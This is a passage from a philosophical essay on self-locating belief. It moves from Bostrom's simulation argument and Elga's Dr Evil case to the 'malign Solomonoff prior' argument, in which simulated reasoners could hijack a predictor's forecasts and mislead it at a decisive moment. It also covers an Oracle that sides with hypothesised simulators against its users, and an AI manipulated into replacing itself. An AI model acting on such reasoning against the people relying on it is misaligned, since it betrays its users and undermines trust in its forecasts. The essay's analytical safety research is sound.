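For the third premise, let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to simulate their ancestors, and let *N* be the average number of complete histories that each of them runs. There are then *fN* simulated histories for every real one, and the simulated fraction is

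$$\frac{fN}{fN + 1}$$

If *f* is 0.01 and *N* is 1,000, then *fN* is 10 and the fraction is 10/11, or about 0.91. One in a hundred civilisations runs 1,000 simulated histories, so 1,000 of every 1,100 histories are simulated. The formula assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as a real one. If it contained only a tenth as many, the fraction would be 1/2.

If *N* is a million, the fraction exceeds 1/2 unless fewer than one civilisation in a million runs simulations. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run simulations of their ancestors, almost none of the survivors want to, or we are almost certainly simulated. He thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three. He also noted that if humans began running such simulations, this would be strong evidence against the first two,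 leaving only the third. This evidence would come from the fact that the simulations ran, regardless of their output.

The fourth premise is an indifference principle. Bostrom supported it with the example of a stretch of DNA that *x* per cent of people carry with no noticeable effect. If you haven't had your genes tested, you should be *x* per cent confident that you carry it. This is good advice, but whether you carry the DNA is a fact about the world, determined by what you inherited from your parents. No comparable process assigns you to a simulated life or a real one.

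### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Indifference is easier to defend when people have exactly the same experiences. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines Dr Evil in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defence Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr Evil's, and he is reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

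Elga argues that Dr Evil should surrender. Nobody can harm him on the moon, but after reading the message he should think it just as likely that he is Dup.

Dr Evil can't establish that he is Dr Evil from his memories of growing up, because he knows that Dup has the same memories and is wrong about whose they are. Elga compares this with having someone else's childhood memories transplanted into your head, including one of a one-eyed teddy bear. You could be confident that somebody once held such a bear and equally confident that it wasn't you. Similarly, Dr Evil can trust his memories as a record of Dr Evil's life without trusting that he is the person who lived it.

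Elga's principle applies only to centred worlds that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. You may still give a very low probability to being a lone brain in a vat, because that would be a different possible world. Elga contrasts this with a story that Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that their experiences come from a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains have experiences just like his, he can't dismiss the possibility that he is one of them, because it is consistent with everything he believes about the world.

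### Why equal odds?

Being unsure whether one is Dup doesn't by itself make the odds even. Elga adds a coin toss to show that the odds should be even. Researchers put a man called Al to sleep, toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. Both men then wake with the same experiences. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes.

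1. It should be 10 per cent, as it was the night before.
2. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al, because the toss had no effect on the duplication.
3. It should also be 10 per cent if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second and third claims imply that "tails and Al" is as likely as "tails and duplicate". Since tails has a probability of 90 per cent, each of these has a probability of 45 per cent. By the second claim, "heads and Al" is a ninth as likely as "tails and Al", so its probability is 5 per cent. That leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate". Al therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being Al.

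Elga defends the third claim with a variation in which only one of the two men wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes remembers being Al. Someone was going to wake with this memory however the coin landed, so he learns nothing about the coin from waking up. He therefore can't infer from the memory that he is Al and that the coin landed heads.

Elga's argument depends mainly on the third claim. Suppose Al is 80 per cent confident that he is Al, however the coin landed. His credences are then 8 per cent for "heads and Al", 2 per cent for "heads and duplicate", 72 per cent for "tails and Al" and 18 per cent for "tails and duplicate". These credences are consistent with the first two claims. But if he learns that either "heads and Al" or "tails and duplicate" is true, as in the third claim, his credence in heads rises to 8/26, or about 31 per cent. Someone who thinks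 that Al may favour his own memories will accept this result, so critics have objected that Elga's argument is circular.

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares the mistake to a common one about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Many people think there is no reason to switch doors, although switching wins two times in three. Adlam objects to applying the same probability to both versions of the story. When only one man wakes, the two remaining possibilities belong to different worlds, and the chance of heads determines how likely each is. She sees no reason to use that number when both men wake, because nothing comparable determines which of them Al is.

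Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, rejects the principle on more general grounds. He thinks such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces a risk and knows the odds, but Dr Evil doesn't know any odds, and assigning 1/2 to each possibility treats his ignorance as if it were knowledge of a fair wheel. This is a good reason to doubt that the odds must be exactly even, but it doesn't make it reasonable for Dr Evil to be certain that he is safe.

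Elga is uneasy that, on his principle, the fate of the Earth might depend on a race to create brains in vats. Dr Evil could have prepared for the message by filling his base with brains that share his experiences and will be tortured if they surrender. With 98 of them, he would have a 1 per cent chance of being Dup and a 98 per cent chance of being one of the brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions.

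### Three copies of a predictor

A predictor that is a computer program could put itself in Dr Evil's position. Suppose it saves its complete state and starts *k* exact simulations from it. It then passes on to them every symbol it receives, including one that announces that the copies are running. There are now *k* + 1 places with the same record, so equal weights give it a probability of

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

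of being the original. With three copies, this is 1/4. A moment earlier, it was certain that it was the original.

Bayes's rule can't produce this change, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1. If the predictor was sure the launch would work, it already knew there would be one original and three copies, so it has learned nothing new about the world. But its record used to fit only one place in that world, and now it fits four. Elga describes a similar loss in the case of O'Leary, a man locked in the boot of his car who knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. At nine o'clock he knows exactly what situation he is in, but at one o'clock he doesn't, although he has made no mistake and nobody has misled him.

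The result depends on where the copies begin. If they go through the record from its first symbol instead of starting from a saved state, all four places look the same to the predictor at every stage. A predictor that knew from the start that these runs would happen should then have given itself a 1/4 chance of being the original throughout, and launching the runs would not change that probability.

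The figure of 1/4 assumes that the copies only receive the message about the launch and don't launch anything themselves. If each copy really started three more, there would be 13 predictors after two rounds and 40 after three, and the original's share would keep shrinking with each round, though a finite computer couldn't continue this forever.

The uncertainty affects the predictor's forecast only if the four streams are about to diverge. Suppose the original will see a 1 next and the three copies will each see a 0. The forecast for a 1 falls from certainty to 1/4 when the copies start, and with 999 copies it would fall to 1/1000. A predictor that disliked 1s could make itself confident of seeing a 0 by starting more copies, but the original would still see a 1.

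It is also unclear who could check the forecast. Each of the four privately finds out what comes next, but an engineer watching all of them sees one 1 and three 0s, as planned. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, regard this as a general feature of duplication. They argue that a physical theory can't always provide a single set of probabilities for what all the observers will see, and that duplicating people is enough to cause the problem, even without quantum physics. In the predictor's case, the world program specifies what happens at each of the four places but doesn't specify "what I will see".

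### When the copies have different addresses

Locator weights can make the original's probability higher or lower than 1/4. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the original's place. The table shows how that probability changes with the length of each copy's locator (the lengths are invented).

| Bits for the original | Bits for each copy | Probability of being the original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1/4, or 0.25 |
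| 20 | 22 | 4/7, or 0.57 |
| 20 | 18 | 1/13, or 0.08 |

A copy's locator might be longer than the original's because it has to specify the original's laboratory and then the right part of a computer inside it. It might be shorter if the computer stores its data in a simple, regular way. The predictor can't tell which from its record, and the answer might depend on the universal machine.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, makes the same objection to Bostrom's argument. He replaces Bostrom's count of people with a sum in which each mind's weight depends on how short a program can extract it from the history of the universe. If *S* is the number of simulated minds, *R* the number of real ones, and *s* and *r* their average weights, the probability of being simulated is

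$$\frac{S\,s}{S\,s + R\,r}$$

When the average weights are equal, this is Bostrom's fraction. Leuenberger sees no reason to expect equal weights. Extracting a mind from a brain and extracting one from a computer are different tasks, and the lengths of the programs that do so could easily differ by more than a few bits. With ten simulated people for every real one, as in the example above, even small differences in length have a large effect.

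| Extra bits to extract a simulated mind | Probability of being simulated |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.997 |
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.01 |

Leuenberger concludes that there is another possibility besides Bostrom's three, in which civilisations survive and run a great many simulations but we are probably not in one, because simulated minds carry so little weight.

This shows how much Bostrom's argument depends on counting everyone equally, but it doesn't provide an alternative estimate. Leuenberger admits that nobody can currently calculate the weights, and he calls finding good approximations a grand challenge. He also concludes from the formula that if engineers built artificial minds on hardware that gave them extremely low weights, people could exploit those minds without having to consider them as equals. Many people would find this disturbing and take it as a reason to doubt that the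 length of a program measures how much a mind should count.

### From certain to nearly certain

Adlam's objection applies to any fixed set of weights, equal or not. Accepting it also means rejecting the step from certainty to near-certainty. If you know that nobody with your experiences is simulated, you can be certain that you aren't. It seems to follow that if exactly one such person in 1,000 is simulated, you should be 99.9 per cent confident that you aren't. Adlam replies, as with the 1,000 observers who see a 1 next, that the certainty came from a fact about the world. In this case, the fact is that experiences like yours don't occur in simulations, which is false if even one simulated person has them.

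She is right that the exception removes this reason for certainty. But someone who learns of it still has to decide how confident to be that they aren't simulated. On Adlam's view, any level of confidence is permissible, so Dr Evil may remain certain that he is Dr Evil and ignore the threat. If he does, Dup will reason the same way, and the Force will torture Dup. Adlam would say that this matters only to the extent that Dr Evil cares what happens to Dup. She suggests making the simulation argument's conclusion depend on what people care about too. Its supporters should say that anyone who cares equally about all their exact duplicates should assign a high credence to being simulated, instead of telling people that they are probably simulated.

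### Evidence from inside a simulation

The people in Bostrom's simulations wouldn't usually be exact duplicates of anyone. Suppose you wake in a white room and read a sign that you know is true. It says that ten people are in rooms like yours, and that nine are simulated squid people with tentacles and one is an unsimulated human. You look down and see ordinary arms. It would be silly to conclude that you are 90 per cent likely to be simulated, because none of the nine sees what you see.

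Our own position may be similar. Historians in the distant future could simulate millions of people in the twenty-first century, but they wouldn't know which books are on your shelf, and their simulated people would have different ones. If a predictor's record includes the shelf, only one place in such a world program matches the record, and that place isn't in a simulation. Leuenberger also expects simulated histories to differ from real ones because simulators would have to take shortcuts. He therefore thinks that a person's state of mind contains enough information to determine whether they are simulated, but that people lack the computing power to use it. That would be a failure of logical learning, whereas the predictor with three exact copies couldn't find its place with any amount of computation.

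Pointing to a bookshelf seems like a bad way to prove that you aren't simulated, because simulated people have bookshelves too and could offer the same proof.

The evidence for the second premise has a further problem. We believe that future computers could simulate people because of what we know about physics and microchips. If we are simulated, we learned this from a world that somebody designed, and it may not be true of the computers outside that world. The argument therefore seems to undermine the evidence it relies on.

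Bostrom has replied that he starts by assuming that the world is as we believe, and then shows that those beliefs require us to revise them. This is a legitimate way to argue, even if we end up giving up the original beliefs. Someone who now distrusts all their evidence about the outside world also can't use that evidence to show that they live outside a simulation. If we are simulated, at least one simulation of people exists, so such simulations are possible and only their number is in doubt.

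Carlsmith prefers to avoid the problem by making the argument without empirical assumptions, such as how much computing power advanced civilisations would have. He defends the conclusion that either simulated beings of certain types don't greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are simulated. This rules out believing both that such simulated beings greatly outnumber unsimulated ones and that we are not simulated.

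The repaired argument compares whole worlds instead of places within one world. Suppose you take seriously a world in which someone with your exact record lives in the one real history, which leads to 1,000 simulated ones. You should then also take seriously worlds with the same structure in which the person with your record lives in one of the 1,000. If each history, real or simulated, has the same tiny chance of containing your record, the record is about 1,000 times more likely to occur in a simulated history than in the real one. You can no longer use your bookshelf to tell which kind of history you are in, because it is part of the record in all of these worlds. The same is true of everything you have read about microchips, so the argument doesn't need to assume that any of it is accurate.

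This version also avoids much of Adlam's criticism. The possibilities belong to different worlds, so the uncertainty is superficial in her sense, and reasons for thinking one world more probable than another are relevant. But the argument now depends on the prior over worlds. If simulators were mostly interested in squid people, a simulated history might be only a ten-thousandth as likely as a real one to contain a record like yours. The odds would be 10 to 1 against your being simulated, even with 1,000 simulations.

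It is also hard to say which worlds have the same structure. One could match a world in which humans simulate squid people with one in which squid people simulate humans, but it isn't obvious that the two deserve similar priors. A large enough number of simulated histories can also outweigh almost any doubt about a hypothesis. A hypothesis with a prior of one in a billion, on which there are 10^15 simulated histories, would be favored over the hypothesis of a single real history by about a million to one. Giving less weight to longer world programs does little to prevent this, because a number like 10^15 takes very few bits to write. If the prior also penalizes the bits needed to specify the predictor's location, picking one history out of 10^15 can take about 50 bits, which cancels the advantage. But picking one out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, which also cancels the original odds of 1,000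 to 1.

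## Predictors that leave themselves out of the worlds they simulate

A predictor that runs on an ordinary computer can look for itself in the worlds it simulates and may find several copies, but one that follows Solomonoff induction exactly will find none, because programs generate all its candidate worlds and no program can carry out Solomonoff induction.

Suppose some program could compute the ideal predictor's forecasts. Someone could then write a contrary program that computes the forecast at each step and prints whichever symbol the predictor considers less likely. This program would be one of the predictor's candidates. If it were 1,000 bits long, the bound that Rathmanner and Hutter present would limit the sum of the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong symbols to about 693. But the predictor would give a wrong symbol a probability of at least 1/2 at every step, so the sum would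 pass that limit by step 1,387. Therefore, no program can compute the ideal predictor's forecasts. A candidate world can contain computers that approximate Solomonoff induction, but not the ideal predictor.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the same gap in AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose its actions. They compare AIXI to a video game player who learns about the game only through the screen and buttons and doesn't believe that they are being simulated by the game.

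This outsider's view has odd results. In Filan's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, gives the example of someone throwing a towel over the predictor's camera, which turns every pixel black. A physicist would dismiss the theory that the laws of nature change whenever this happens, since the whole universe would have to depend on what one camera records. But "all the pixels are black" is a very simple event in the predictor's record, so a program needs few extra bits to make an exception for it. If the exception took ten bits (an invented figure), the theory would start with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the predictor saw before the towel landed would count against it.

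### The anthropic update

A program's length doesn't depend on what anyone does with its output. A locator can read a stream of symbols from inside a star or a dust cloud as well as from a camera, and very few of these streams go into a predictor. Cole Wyeth's essay *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out that Solomonoff induction doesn't favor those few, although any predictor of our universe is part of it.

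In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor describes a case where this matters. People give a predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor. The next bits will come from a person who is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room, and the others want that person's answer now. The sequence is therefore the input to a predictor with a particular prior, and people will act on the forecast. Conditioning on facts like these is called an *anthropic update*.

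The update can be very large. Suppose a world contains 2^60 places with locators of equal length, and only 2^20 of them, about a million, supply a predictor with its input. Picking one of all the places takes 60 bits, but picking one that supplies a predictor's input takes only 20. The update makes each of those million places 2^40 times more probable and rules out the rest. If only 2^10 of the million affect an important decision, conditioning on that too reduces the number of bits needed to 10.

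The update may not use evidence. A record is by definition what a predictor has observed, so no record could show that it wasn't a predictor's input. The predictor could therefore assume before its first observation that its record will be a predictor's input, just as SSA assumes that one is an observer. This assumption would then be part of the prior, which would give no weight to locators that point inside stars. The forecasts would be the same either way, because the order in which a predictor conditions on two facts makes no difference. A predictor does need evidence for more specific facts, such as that its forecast will decide whether a city builds a dam, because they aren't true of every predictor.

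Solomonoff induction can't use the general fact or the specific ones in this way. It assigns probabilities to sequences of symbols, and "these symbols are a predictor's input" isn't a sequence of symbols. If the camera films the computer it is connected to, the programs that reproduce the footage gain weight, but they would gain just as much if the computer belonged to someone else. The designers could build the general fact into the prior by choosing a universal machine on which all the short locators point to predictors, but they would then have to define in advance what counts as a predictor.

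### The malign-prior argument

The inhabitants of a simulated world could make the anthropic update even though Solomonoff induction can't. In 2016, Paul Christiano used this to argue that the universal distribution is "malign", meaning that beings with their own aims may control some of its forecasts through what some of its programs compute. Mark Xu sets out the steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

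1. Some very short programs generate large, lawful worlds. Xu's example is the Game of Life, whose rules programmers have squeezed into six bytes. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern and a way of reading out symbols might take 16 bytes in all, and that a world with intelligent life might take between 10 and 1,000.
2. If such a world runs for long enough, reasoners evolve in it and gradually take control of much of it.
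3. They discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that the program for their world has a lot of weight in the universal distribution, and that their own actions affect what it prints.
4. Some of them want to influence other worlds. They look for people who use the universal distribution to make important decisions, and simulate those people's records.
5. They work out which places in their own world have the shortest locators, such as the cells that were alive at the beginning, and write one of the records there, symbol by symbol.
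6. The program for their world, together with a locator for that place, now reproduces the record. It survives alongside the direct program, which simulates our world and reads the camera.
7. When the important decision arrives, they write whichever symbol will produce the outcome they want.

Such a detour can make a program shorter, even though it adds a step. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary programming language in which one must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to type one command, at ten times the usual length, that runs ordinary Python, and then write the rest in Python. Similarly, the shortest way to specify a record may be through a simpler world whose inhabitants have copied it.

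The reasoners save bits by ignoring records that don't interest them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a version of the universal distribution that favours the reasoners' own world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those worlds would save 20 to 30 bits, and concentrating on the important decisions would save another ten.

The following costs are invented.

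| What the program has to specify | Direct program | Program with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 90 | 80 |
| Where to read the symbols | 110 | 20 |
| That the reasoners decide to do this | 0 | 10 |
| Which record they copy | 0 | 40 |
| Total bits | 200 | 150 |

The program with reasoners is 50 bits shorter, so the odds are 2^50 to 1 in its favour, or about 10^15 to 1. The record can't change these odds while both programs reproduce it. But nobody knows the real figures. If it took 100 bits instead of 40 to specify which record the reasoners copy, their program would need 210 bits, and the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the direct program.

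Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for years and then mislead without containing an instruction to mislead. The program contains the laws of a world, and the deception follows from what the inhabitants decide to do, just as a short program for physics can generate a world with wars without describing them. This is Xu's answer to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that is always correct.

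The first wrong symbol would rule out the reasoners' program, but this might happen too late. Kosoy described to Filan an AI that expects something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different program and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself and nothing wonderful happens, which shows that its forecast was false, but the replacement is already in control. Filan mentioned a version in which the threatened punishment is so terrible that the AI always obeys, and so never finds out that the threat was empty.

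### Guessing where to write

Critics have questioned whether the reasoners could carry out step 5. Nothing in their world shows them which place the program reads, or how it turns what it finds there into symbols. For every program that prints a 1 in certain circumstances, an equally long one prints a 0 in the same circumstances. The reasoners can only guess, so calculating the weight of their success requires adding bits for the luck they need.

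One critic estimated that the stages take 96 bits in total: 18 for reasoners to evolve, 18 for the program not to have started printing before they are ready, 40 for a good guess about the place, 15 for deciding to copy important records, and five for deciding to mislead at the end. The same critic thought that about 30 bits would be enough for a program that makes the anthropic update directly, by searching possible worlds for the inputs of important predictors and printing them. Such a program has no inhabitants who want to mislead anyone. Both methods then need the same number of bits to pick out our record, so on these figures the direct program is 2^66 times more probable. But the critic was very unsure, and gave a range of 18 to 150 bits for the guess about the place alone.

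Christiano replied that the reasoners don't need to know how the program reads their world. If they get the code backwards, the program prints 1001 where the record is 0110, and the predictor discards that program. Any program that survives reads the code correctly, so its next symbol is the one they intended. The reasoners can also write in many places at once. The direct program also depends on luck, because almost no locator reads one particular camera, and nobody installed that camera with short locators in mind.

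Christiano also doubted that "the input of an important predictor" is easier to specify than a place that a whole civilisation has tried to make conspicuous. The critic allowed 20 bits for the reasoners' two decisions, which implies that only about one civilisation in a million would make the attempt. Christiano found this surprisingly low but not totally indefensible.

His answer about the reversed code is convincing because the record rules out the wrong guesses. The rest of the disagreement is about how long certain programs would be, and nobody has written those programs.

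Different civilisations might also want different outcomes, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu thinks a single world could still dominate, since a world whose program is ten bits shorter than its rivals' has about 1,000 times the weight of each. If there were 100 equally simple worlds, their civilisations could agree to each act with a probability of 1 per cent, giving each a hundredth of the influence on average.

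### Simulating someone who uses the prior

In step 4, the reasoners simulate people who use the universal distribution. But the reasoners and anyone they can simulate live in worlds that programs generate. The contrary program shows that no such world contains a predictor that uses the universal distribution exactly. At best, the reasoners can study people who use an approximation.

This creates a difficulty for Christiano's argument. Anyone designing a practical approximation would want answers in a reasonable time, so they would give little weight to slow programs. A program that simulates billions of years of galaxies to produce a few symbols is extremely slow. The reasoners therefore have a lot of influence on the exact universal distribution, which nobody they can simulate uses, but hardly any on the practical methods that people do use.

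The reasoners also face a problem with timing. To find out exactly how a predictor will respond to their world, they would have to simulate the predictor, which is running a simulation of their world, which contains them and their simulation. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because the computer also has to simulate everything else in that world. Suppose the simulated copy of their world runs 1,000 times more slowly than the original. When the original is ten billion years old, the copy has reached only ten million years, long before the reasoners evolved. By the time they see their simulated predictor read a symbol from the copy, the corresponding moment in their own world is far in the past, and they can no longer change what they wrote.

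Defenders of the argument reply that influencing a decision doesn't require a complete simulation of it. One of ten experts advising a government can often guess what the other nine will say and whom the ministers will trust. Similarly, the reasoners could work out how predictors generally behave without running any of them to the end. On this view, assuming they can do this perfectly is a harmless simplification.

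The person who raised the difficulty doubts that it is harmless, and compares ignoring it to ignoring the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing. The layer takes up almost no space, but a theory that leaves it out gets the air's effect on the wing wrong. Small errors could matter just as much when a world contains a model of a predictor that contains a model of the world. Christiano's argument is also incomplete because nobody has shown that the reasoners could learn enough about the universal distribution to use their influence on it.

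### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth was originally sceptical for a different reason. He thought that the universal distribution represents correct reasoning, so if it gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously, and calling the simulators' influence an attack would be misleading. He changed his mind after conversations at a conference in 2025, when he accepted that people know the predictor is part of the universe and that Solomonoff induction leaves this out.

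He calls the world in which someone relies on the universal distribution Predictoria, and the world of the simulators Adversaria. His essay quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes that both worlds have the same laws, *P*, but different starting conditions. Let *K* stand for the length of the shortest description. The program for the real planet in Predictoria then has a length of about

$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_{\text{Pred}} \mid P) + K(\text{locator}_{\text{planet}})$$

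and the program for one simulated planet has a length of about

$$K(P) + K(\text{start}_{\text{Adv}} \mid P) + K(\text{locator}_{\text{simulation}})$$

Adversaria's technology adds nothing to the second sum, because that technology develops from the starting conditions. If the two sums are equal and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the real planet has only about a trillionth of the total weight. But this assumes that a simulated planet is no harder to locate than a real one. The extra bits needed to pick one simulation out of a trillion could cancel the simulations' advantage, as they could for Bostrom's simulated histories.

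Wyeth used to think that Adversaria had no advantage, because its locator also has to specify a planet. He now thinks it has one, because the people of Adversaria would only simulate planets where someone makes decisions. This removes most of the places that a locator for Predictoria has to choose between. He doesn't know whether the shorter locator makes up for the added length of describing Adversaria.

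Adversaria must also overcome the following obstacles.

- It has to be simple, but intelligent life must evolve in it without the program specifying intelligence directly.
- Life probably has to evolve quickly, because specifying a very late time may take too many bits.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing worlds they can never reach. Wyeth thinks this may be a philosophical mistake.
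- They need enormous computing power, and may have to coordinate with rival civilisations that they can't easily reason about.
- Predictoria must have computable laws, and preferably simple ones.
- People in Predictoria must be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

Even if Adversaria meets all these conditions, it starts with no overwhelming advantage, and it loses weight every time a decisive moment passes without interference. If these moments are easy to single out because their descriptions are short, they can't be common. For instance, fewer than 1,024 of the first million steps can have descriptions shorter than ten bits. A predictor should eventually learn that nobody will interfere, but this could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal distribution probably isn't malign in practice, although he no longer sees an obvious flaw in the argument.

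Wyeth compares the argument to one for the existence of God. In that argument, it is surprising that you are a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps the universe's creator is a thinking being who takes a personal interest in you, and you should do what He wants. Wyeth thinks Solomonoff induction gives this kind of reasoning more weight than we might, because it leaves a predictor with something like surprise at finding itself inside a robot.

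A reader of the essay suggested that a sensible decision-maker would refuse to give in, since simulators have no reason to threaten someone who ignores them. Another replied that choosing any policy requires beliefs about one's situation, and those beliefs come from the same prior. The simulators' forecasts would look to the predictor like its own beliefs about what happens next, and nothing would mark them as a threat.

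### The same argument without short programs

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* doesn't mention program length until the end. In its story, humans ask a truthful machine called the Oracle whether their president will be satisfied in ten years if they go to war with their alien neighbours, and whether the answer changes if they give up territory instead. The humans would win the war by any normal calculation. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so simulated Oracles probably far outnumber real ones. It also concludes that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans', and would arrange for the president to regret going to war. It therefore predicts that the president will be satisfied if the humans give up territory.

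An Oracle that reasons this way is applying Bostrom's simulation argument to itself. Short programs matter only if the universe is infinite. There may then be infinitely many simulated Oracles and infinitely many real ones, and description length is one way to compare them.

Suppose the aliens are about to take over a farmer's planet. The farmer objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees this would be a good point if the farmer existed, but it has heard only one sentence from him and assumes the simulators made up nothing else. They disagree because each reasons from their own experiences.

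The essay mainly blames the question the humans asked. They wanted to make a good decision but asked for a probability. Suppose there are a million simulated crises for every real one, and the real decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. The Oracle is almost certainly in a simulation, yet the real decision matters 1,000 times as much as all the simulated ones together. If the humans had asked which choice would do the most good, the simulations would hardly have affected the answer. This is a good solution for someone who cares about total consequences and knows how large they are, but it doesn't make the Oracle's forecasts any more useful.

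### Copies, zoos and importance

Another remedy is to give the predictor the information that Solomonoff induction lacks. *Naturalised* induction, also called embedded induction, treats the predictor as a physical part of the world it predicts. Such a predictor could make the anthropic update itself, so reasoners in other worlds would lose this advantage over it. Writing a record in a conspicuous place wouldn't help them, because the predictor would give no weight to a place where nobody makes forecasts.

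Taylor argues that aliens could respond by building predictors. Suppose they guess the beginning of our record, build many naturalised predictors, and give each one this record followed by symbols of their choosing. If the aliens built 999 out of every 1,000 predictors with our record, a predictor that gives equal weight to all predictors with that record will be 99.9 per cent confident of seeing the aliens' symbols next. The anthropic update removes the stars and dust clouds but keeps the copies, because they are predictors.

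Perhaps a predictor could learn to recognise simulations and exclude them. Taylor replies that the aliens could instead use real planets, by turning some of their galaxies into "zoos" with planets like those on which life evolves naturally. They could then use microscopic robots to influence what the person in the sealed room says. These planets would contain real people and real predictors, so a rule against simulations wouldn't exclude them.

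A natural Earth differs from a zoo in how much its inhabitants can affect the rest of the universe. Taylor considers giving more weight to predictors whose forecasts have larger consequences, much as the Oracle's users should have done. But someone would have to specify what is important before the predictor had learned anything about the world. If the measure counted access to a region of space that was in fact worthless, the aliens could give their zoos access to it. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance, and says that Christiano is too.

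A commenter on Taylor's essay argues that nobody needs to specify such a measure for an agent with the right goals, because it will care most about the situations where its actions matter most. But if the agent learns its goals by watching a human teacher, the aliens can influence those goals by influencing its forecasts of what the teacher will do.

The commenter also suggests shortening the direct explanation. The designers could let the predictor refer to its own source code using almost no bits. A locator could then be the instruction "find the place where this code is running", which might be much shorter than directions to a particular camera. This wouldn't rule out the copies, but it might at least keep the true explanation from having negligible weight compared with theirs.

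### Penalties on running time

Predicting one person in a room shouldn't require a theory about alien civilisations. A *speed prior* gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run, so it seems to heavily penalise any program that has to simulate a universe of zoos before simulating the room.

Taylor doubts that it would work, because a program could reach the same forecast without simulating any zoos. It could reason in general terms about how likely Earth is to be in one, and such reasoning might be short and fast. A reader wondered how the program could know which symbols the aliens would choose without simulating them. Taylor doesn't answer this in the essay, though people often predict what others want without simulating their brains.

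A commenter on Wyeth's essay prefers a stricter limit, under which the predictor considers only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time. This makes the method computable. Its total error, measured in bits, is still no greater than the length of the best program within the limits. But simulating our universe takes an enormous amount of computation, so the limits would almost certainly exclude any program that does it. The predictor would have to rely on whatever fast program happened to forecast well, and nobody would know what that program was doing.

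The limit on total error doesn't exclude malign programs either. A program that is right a million times and then wrong once has a very small total error, even if the one mistake comes when someone asks whether to go to war.

### Including the predictor among its own hypotheses

Some researchers have tried to fix the original problem, that the predictor is harder to compute than anything in its candidate worlds. The most direct approach is to treat an agent's actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version of AIXI that does this, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses have to explain the whole history of actions and observations as though a single process had produced both.

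Wyeth and Hutter find that this can fail in a very simple environment, one that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. If the agent does 0, 1, 1, the full history is 001111. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct observations so far shrinks towards zero. Those sequences are uncomputable and chosen by an opponent, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one by itself.

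A small change to the probabilities removes this failure. Under the universal distribution, the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to less than one, because some programs stop printing. If the predictor divides both by their sum, it eventually learns any environment that follows a deterministic rule, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this also works for environments with chance events.

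They consider *reflective oracles* a better approach. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, and a reflective one also answers questions about machines that consult it. The contrary program seems to make this impossible, since a machine could query the oracle about its own next output and then print the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering such questions at random. If it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the machine also prints each with equal probability, and a forecast of 1/2 is correct.

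A version of AIXI with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. A computer can approximate one reflective oracle, in that its answers eventually settle, but the agent remains an ideal with unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this approach to prediction. It defines a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents that use that same predictor, and proves that one exists for a broad range of priors, including a Solomonoff-type prior. A predictor can therefore consistently consider worlds that contain it. The proof doesn't show that the predictor gives those worlds the extra weight that the anthropic update would require, or that it could distinguish itself from an alien copy.

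### Looking for one's own program

Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory in which the agent finds itself by looking for its own source code. The "infra-Bayesian" part replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent chooses the action whose worst result across the set is best. This helps when the truth is too complicated to be among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the even-numbered symbols in a sequence follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered ones follow no rule the agent has considered. Kosoy explained to Filan that an ordinary Bayesian may then fail to learn even the simple rule. An infra-Bayesian can adopt the hypothesis that the even symbols follow the rule and the odd ones could be anything.

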